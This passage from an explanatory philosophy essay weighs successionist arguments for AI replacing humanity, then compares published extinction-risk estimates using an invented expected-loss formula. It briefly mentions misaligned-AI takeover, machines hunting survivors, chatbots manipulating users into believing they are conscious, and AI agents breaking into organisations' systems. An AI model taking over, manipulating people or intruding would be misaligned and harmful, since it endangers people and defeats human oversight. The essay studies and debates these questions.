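The premise that humanity could die out with little harm to living people is doubtful if most of them do not want it to happen. Kulveit writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could achieve their aim only by force or trickery. Shiller rejects force, but his proposal would then require almost everyone to agree, because a small group that went on having children could repopulate the Earth within centuries. His argument could give people a reason to choose replacement without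 justifying imposing it on them.

Kulveit also objects that people today have no right to decide for all possible future humans. This is less persuasive, because future humans cannot consent to existing any more than they can consent to never existing. If their consent mattered, it would be hard to justify having children.

Kulveit has a better argument for waiting. He accepts that some later version of humanity might want to hand over the world, but thinks humans could first become much wiser, individually and collectively. Waiting would leave them free to choose replacement later, because only replacement is irreversible. Shiller could answer that every century of delay would prevent a vast number of happy artificial lives. Whether that is a loss depends on whether it is bad for happy beings never to exist, which is the old dispute about neutrality.

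The lack of consent is a more serious problem for people who would accept whatever AI development produces. The replacement Shiller proposes would be gradual and voluntary, and the successors would have excellent lives. A takeover by misaligned AI might have none of these features. The researcher in New York who was content for humanity to end could consent only for himself, though his company's products could affect everyone. Kulveit complains that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then treat it as support for whichever form is likely if nobody intervenes.

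### Whether humans and successors could share the world

Shiller's third premise, that resources are finite, implies that every human takes up resources that a happier being could use, but not that humanity has to end. Suppose the world's resources would produce 100 units of well-being if humans had them all, and 1,000 if artificial beings did. If humans kept a hundredth of the resources, they would produce 1 unit and their successors 990, for a total of 991, only 9 fewer than if humans went extinct.

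This is awkward for Shiller, because his own principle is that people should make great improvements when doing so requires little sacrifice. Handing over the first 99% of resources might be a great improvement, but handing over the last 1% would improve the total by less than 1% and would eliminate humanity. His suggestion of a token population would also avoid extinction, since a species with a few small communities is not extinct.

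Artificial beings might not want the same places as humans. They would not need farmland or breathable air, and they could use energy in space that no human could reach. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Danaher's suggestion that people could have both human and artificial offspring therefore seems quite feasible in terms of land and energy.

Someone who thinks only the total matters could reply that 9 units might represent billions of happy lives. This reply is consistent, but it requires a much more demanding principle than the one Shiller defends, and it would apply equally to any human luxury today. Coexistence also faces a practical difficulty, because successors who controlled 99% of everything could take the rest. It would last only while they chose to respect the human share or something stronger made them respect it.

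### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers why people might come to believe in successionism whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI want to think of themselves as good, but they know the argument that the technology they are making more powerful could destroy humanity. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a conflict cognitive dissonance. Someone who decides that AI is humanity's rightful heir no longer has to feel this discomfort, because they can see themselves as a hero of cosmic history instead of a villain.

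Kulveit describes other sources of tension, including grief at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe and the wish to be on the winning side. Many people have also learned to expect new technology to improve their lives. He thinks the pressure is greatest on those who work closest to AI. They can combine ideas that are already popular, such as disgust at human cruelty or the belief that progress is unstoppable, instead of inventing a new ideology. They can also turn arguments against racism into a warning not to discriminate against digital minds.

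AI systems may spread some of these ideas themselves. A chatbot character that persuades people it is conscious may get more attention and protection from them, so such characters could become more common. Kulveit notes that developers work against this by training their systems to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious.

The account is plausible, but Kulveit illustrates it with quotations and does not test it. He also recognises that engineers more commonly ease the dissonance in other ways, such as telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is best for responsible people to build AI first. Dissonance alone therefore does not explain why someone would become a successionist rather than an optimist.

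Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false, even if the explanation is correct. Kulveit deliberately sets aside whether successionism is true for most of the essay, though he considers it false and dangerous and lists counterarguments in an appendix. One reader objected that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety, who can also see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about ideas of AI doom, and that several examples would have been better than one.

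The explanation can still affect how much weight to give other people's opinions. If AI researchers would find successionism comforting whether or not it was true, the fact that some of them believe it is poor evidence for it. That is a reason to look at the arguments themselves. Shiller's premises are no weaker because some people have a motive to accept them.

### The charge of "digital eugenics"

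Torres (2025) objects to successionist ideas under the name "digital eugenics". *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* begins with an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the technology investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated. A pause is weak evidence of what anyone believes. Torres also defines digital eugenicists as people who "want to do away with biology altogether".

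In a footnote to *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) applied the phrase to Lavazza and Vilaça's paper on artificial successors. Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, replied that the definition did not fit because he and Lavazza had never said that people should do away with biology. They had assumed that extinction was already approaching and asked whether preserving some of humanity's value would be better than doing nothing.

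Vilaça also objected to the label "eugenic", which he said makes a view sound reprehensible before anyone has examined it. He accused Torres of lumping together transhumanism, longtermism and several other movements, and of using two texts by Bostrom to represent transhumanists in general.

Vilaça is right about the definition, since people who would build robots only if humans could not survive are not trying to get rid of biological humans. But a narrower form of the charge deserves a better answer. Eugenicists tried to decide which human traits should continue, and Lavazza and Vilaça discuss the same question for their robots. They would leave out antisocial tendencies, and they ask whether to copy only young people and whether to exclude criminals. To avoid hopeless disagreement, they suggest that an algorithm could make the selection. Someone would still have to choose the algorithm's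 aims and training data, so the disagreement would return at that stage.

Torres's definition fits Shiller better, at least if one includes his footnote about ending all animal life. Shiller also draws on the principle that parents selecting among possible children should choose the one they expect to have the best life. But eugenicists in the twentieth century sterilised many people against their will, whereas Shiller explicitly rejects force. Critics of his conclusion can object to the selection of traits, or to the idea that better lives justify ending a species, without suggesting that he would approve of those crimes.

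## How the value of successors changes the ranking of risks

Human extinction might be a smaller loss if it left flourishing successors than if it left nobody. That could change which risks deserve the most attention, even for people who reject successionism. Ranking the risks on this basis requires estimating how likely each disaster is and judging how much of the future's value would survive it.

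### Published probabilities and what they measure

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people predicted similar dangers. Some were experts on particular risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They argued in teams for months before settling on their forecasts. Rose Hadshar and the institute later compared these forecasts with Ord's.

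The group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). It collected its newest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

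All the figures below except Ord's come from groups. Those from the tournament and AI Impacts are medians. A dash means the sources named here give no figure.

| Who | What the figure measures | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 16.7% |
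| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.0043% | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | – | – | – | About 6% |
| Risk experts, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | – | – | – | 19% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | – | – | – | – |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% | – | – | – | – |

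Hadshar's comparison has no row for climate change.

Ord's figures and the tournament's are for different outcomes. Ord's exclude a peaceful handover to flourishing moral agents, whom he counts as part of humanity, but include a permanent dictatorship over ten billion living people. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. The literal wording covers a happy succession but not the dictatorship. Probably few forecasters were thinking of happy successions, though, since many of their written reasons concern how hard it would be to kill everyone.

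People often overlook the difference. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* called Ord's total a 16% chance of extinction and compared it directly with the tournament's totals. ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes Ord's one in ten for AI as a likelihood of extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarised the AI Impacts median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", although a respondent could have meant that people would be alive but powerless. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, did mean literal extinction when he gave a figure above 10% for the next decade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a probability of avoiding extinction is uninformative without a time span and stated assumptions.

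Measuring a different outcome can even reverse the order of the risks. The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

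### How far to trust the estimates

None of these figures comes from counting past cases, and Ord claimed only to give the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that critics consider Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. Estimates for AI vary most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define doom differently.

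*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, despite discussion, the tournament's experts and superforecasters had not materially changed each other's views after four months. Their forecasting record so far doesn't settle which group is right about existential risk either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did equally well overall and both underestimated AI progress. It also reports no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk.

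Underestimating AI progress matters because the superforecasters' low figure depended partly on when they expected powerful AI. Those who replied to a survey after the tournament were asked to suppose that AI able to replace human labour fully, or to transform the world to a similar degree, would arrive by 2070. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had given for extinction caused by AI without that assumption.

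Only about 10% of the researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Of those who answered, 51% gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. Two smaller surveys from late 2026 found similar divisions. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of 103 researchers gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, while others thought it was low or said that nobody knew enough to estimate it.

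### An example with invented numbers

Let *p* be the chance that a danger ends *Homo sapiens*, *D* the harm of the deaths, and *F* the value of the future that would be lost. Let *s* be the share of *F* that whoever remains would realise. Then:

Expected loss = *p* × [*D* + (1 − *s*) × *F*]

The deaths count in full whoever comes afterwards. Successors can reduce only the second part, the loss of the future.

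The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that *F* is 1,000 times as large as *D*. Climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the species and would leave no successors, so *s* is 0 and the expected loss is 0.001 × 1,001 *D*, or about 1 *D*. AI has a 1 in 10 chance of ending the species, but the machines would realise 90% of the future's value, so *s* is 0.9 and the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 + 100) *D*, or 10.1 *D*.

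In this example, AI is a hundred times as likely as climate change to end the species, but its expected loss is only about ten times as large. The expected losses are equal when *s* is about 0.991. Climate change is therefore the greater concern only if successors are extremely good substitutes, because losing even a tenth of such a valuable future is a hundred times as bad as all the deaths.

| Assumption about AI successors | Expected loss from climate change | Expected loss from AI |
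|---|---|---|
| They realise nothing of value (*s* = 0) | 1 *D* | 100.1 *D* |
| They realise 90% of the value (*s* = 0.9) | 1 *D* | 10.1 *D* |
| They do exactly as well as humans (*s* = 1) | 1 *D* | 0.1 *D* |
| They do better (*s* = 1.2) | 1 *D* | −19.9 *D*, an expected gain |
| They suffer (*s* = −0.5) | 1 *D* | 150.1 *D* |
| The future is ignored (*F* = 0) | 0.001 *D* | 0.1 *D* |

Nobody knows *s*, but with *F* fixed, the expected loss depends only on the average of *s*. Suppose someone is 95% confident that the machines would be conscious and do as well as humans, and thinks they would otherwise feel nothing and have no value. The average is then 0.95, and the expected loss from AI is 5.1 *D*. To rank climate change above AI, this person would need to be more than 99.1% confident. That is a very demanding standard given how little anyone knows about machine consciousness.

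The threshold falls when the two probabilities are closer. If we keep the invented value of *F* but use the superforecasters' actual forecasts for AI and nuclear war, AI ranks below nuclear war once *s* passes about 0.81. The probability of extinction by AI is also disputed. At LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, AI would rank below climate change in the example even if the machines had no value.

Ord's 10% is an estimate of existential catastrophe, which already excludes futures in which the successors flourish. Using it as *p* in the formula and then reducing the loss because they might flourish would count those futures twice. Suppose AI ends *Homo sapiens* in ten of 100 equally likely futures, and the successors flourish in four of those ten. The probability of extinction is 10%, but the probability of existential catastrophe is 6%, plus any futures in which humans survive but lose their potential.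 The 6% already leaves out the four good outcomes, so the loss it is multiplied by should not be reduced for them again. The tournament's figures fit the formula better, although they too include cases in which a few thousand people survive.

### Suffering successors, better successors and no interest in the future

A negative *s* means that the successors make the world worse than an empty one. With the invented numbers, machines with *s* at −0.5 would make AI about 150 times as serious a danger as climate change. Even a small chance of a negative *s* affects the average. If there were a 99% chance that machines would do as well as humans and a 1% chance that *s* was −1, the average would be 0.98. AI's expected loss would then be 2.1 *D*, twice that of climate change.

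If *s* is above 1.001, the formula counts the killing of eight billion people as a gain. Most people would take that as a reason to distrust the formula, which adds up good and bad results but leaves out a victim's right not to be killed. Someone could still use it to compare accidents while holding that no future, however good, justifies murder.

The example also underestimates *F*. If humans survived, they might later create equally good machines without killing anyone, or become such beings themselves. A takeover would remove those possibilities, so *F* should include their value. Successors could still score above 1 if humans would probably have wasted their opportunities. But a takeover cannot be much better than a future in which humans carefully chose the same successors.

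Some views rule out a high *s*. On Finneron-Burns's account of humanity, *s* is about 0 however happy the machines are. If half the future's value lies in humanity itself, *s* cannot be above 0.5, and the expected loss from AI is at least 50.1 *D*.

People who hold the equivalence view, on which only the harm of Going Extinct matters, would set *F* to 0. AI still ranks first in the example, by a factor of a hundred, because the comparison depends only on the chance of everyone dying. But the ranking would leave out most of the harm of climate change. A disaster that killed two billion people and spared six billion would matter enormously on this view, yet the formula gives it no weight because *Homo sapiens* would survive. The same is true of a nuclear famine. People who set *F* to 0 therefore have good reason to rank dangers by expected deaths, and on the superforecasters' figures for catastrophes,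 nuclear war might well come before AI.

Successors can reverse the ranking only if the future is worth a great deal. If *F* were just ten times *D*, the expected loss from climate change would be 0.011 *D*, while the expected loss from AI would be at least 0.1 *D* from the deaths alone. Climate change could then not rank first for any value of *s* up to 1. With these probabilities, it can rank first only if *F* is more than 99 times *D*. Successors are therefore most likely to change the ranking for people who value the long-term future highly and care little whether it is human.

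### Another intelligent species after an asteroid

The example gave climate change an *s* of 0 because no humans or successors would remain. That may be too low for a disaster that spares other animals. Some small mammals survived the Chicxulub impact 66 million years ago, and humans are descended from them. If an asteroid killed every human, another intelligent species might eventually evolve and build a civilisation. It would not be a successor, but it could realise some of the value that *F* measures.

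It is very hard to say how likely this is. As far as anyone knows, science has appeared only once in more than half a billion years of animal life, which might mean that it is rare or takes a long time to develop. Another species would also face asteroids and might invent dangerous machines of its own.

Suppose there is a 30% chance (another invented figure) of a new species that does as well as humans would have done. The expected loss from an asteroid with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity would fall from about 1 *D* to 0.7 *D*. AI successors would then need an *s* of about 0.994, up from 0.991, to rank below the asteroid.

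Expanding machines could take away this second chance. They might cover the land with mines and power stations, or kill any animal that began to compete with them. If they spread to other planets, they might also stop intelligent life from developing there. So a machine takeover could be worse than an asteroid strike even if the machines felt nothing and caused no suffering. On the invented figures, the total loss would be 1,001 *D* after the takeover and 701 *D* after the strike.

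This contradicts the natural assumption that any successor is at least as good as none. The conclusion depends on the machines lasting, since a new species could still evolve if they broke down after a few centuries. It also depends on what people value. Someone who wants humanity itself to continue would see the same loss whether it was followed by a civilisation of intelligent raccoons or one of intelligent machines.

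### Why AI matters even if adding people has no value

Many people who accept the intuition of neutrality would object that *F* consists largely of happy lives that nobody would miss. In their view, an asteroid does terrible harm to the people it kills and little or none by preventing later births. An AI takeover is different because it may leave a populated future, and people can care how that future goes without wanting it to contain more people.

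Suppose AI has a 1 in 10 chance of ending humanity and leaving behind machines whose suffering is 50 times as bad as the deaths. Someone who shared Narveson's view of duties to future people would ignore the lost happiness but count the suffering, so the expected loss would be 5.1 *D*. Climate change, with its 1 in 1,000 chance and no successors, would have an expected loss of 0.001 *D*.

AI could also change how well people live without changing how many there are. Suppose ten billion people will be alive in 2300 whatever happens. Their average well-being will be 80 if AI leaves them free and prosperous, and 20 if it helps a dictator rule them. Since the population is the same in both futures, someone can prefer the first without believing that adding people is good. MacAskill discussed AI takeover under trajectory changes for a similar reason.

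A strict defender of Narveson could reply that the two futures would contain different individuals, so nobody living under the dictatorship would be worse off than they would otherwise have been. On that view, only lives not worth living would count against the dictatorship. AI would still matter, but mainly because of the worst outcomes it might lead to.

The formula does not include the dictatorship, because *p* covers only the end of *Homo sapiens*. The AI Impacts question about permanent disempowerment is closer to this concern than the tournament's question about extinction.

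### Whether worry about AI displaces worry about climate change

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, fear that people already rank superintelligence too high, at the expense of climate change. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which more worry about one danger means less about another unless the pool grows.

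Some threats also attract more worry than the evidence justifies. Agar and Vilaça call these "charismatic", and their main example is Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. They compare it with the Siberian tiger, which people care about far more than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Climate change is like the mole-rat, because to many people in rich countries it mostly seems to mean bad weather.

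Agar and Vilaça distinguish two causes of growing worry about a danger. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger, such as a scientific report. An extrinsic cause, such as a popular film, changes how worried people are without giving them new evidence. They suspect that extrinsic causes account for part of the growing worry about AI. This is plausible, but their article dates from March 2025, and AI agents have since broken into the systems of real organisations. Those break-ins are an intrinsic cause by their definition, even if they are weak evidence that AI could cause extinction.

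The claim that worry about AI displaces worry about climate change needs more support. A direct test would give some people a warning about AI and others an unrelated text, then compare how much each group worried about climate change. Agar and Vilaça report no such test. They also say they don't analyze how likely superintelligence is or how soon it might arrive, so they can't show that people worry about it too much.

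There is some indirect evidence for displacement, at least of money. The tournament's participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among several dangers, and both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Because the budget was fixed, money given to AI could not go to the other dangers. But a person who starts to worry about AI may worry more in total.

Portfolio's report contains some evidence that worry about extinction has not displaced more ordinary worries among AI researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But AI researchers are not typical of the public, and the ordinary worries were also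 about AI, so these results are little evidence about whether worry about extinction displaces worry about climate change.

Agar and Vilaça describe ways around the limit. The world's 8.1 billion people can divide the work, so someone working on cancer research can leave climate change to others. Films can also help an uncharismatic cause. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) showed an absurdly sudden ice age, but Agar and Vilaça accept that it made the climate crisis more vivid.

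Other critics object more broadly to the focus on extinction. TVW reports the objection that talk of doomsday distracts from AI's immediate effects and could lead to rules that favour large companies. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites scholars who think this focus may draw attention away from catastrophes that marginalised and Indigenous peoples are already suffering.

Even if worry about AI did displace worry about climate change, that would not necessarily be a mistake. It would depend on the size of each risk and on what more attention could achieve. The superforecasters' answers show that these two considerations can lead to different priorities. In the survey after the tournament, they gave nuclear war the largest share of $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, but they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 in the world as it was. Hadshar and the institute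 suggest that the superforecasters may have thought AI was underfunded at the time, while still wanting more money in total to go to preventing nuclear war.
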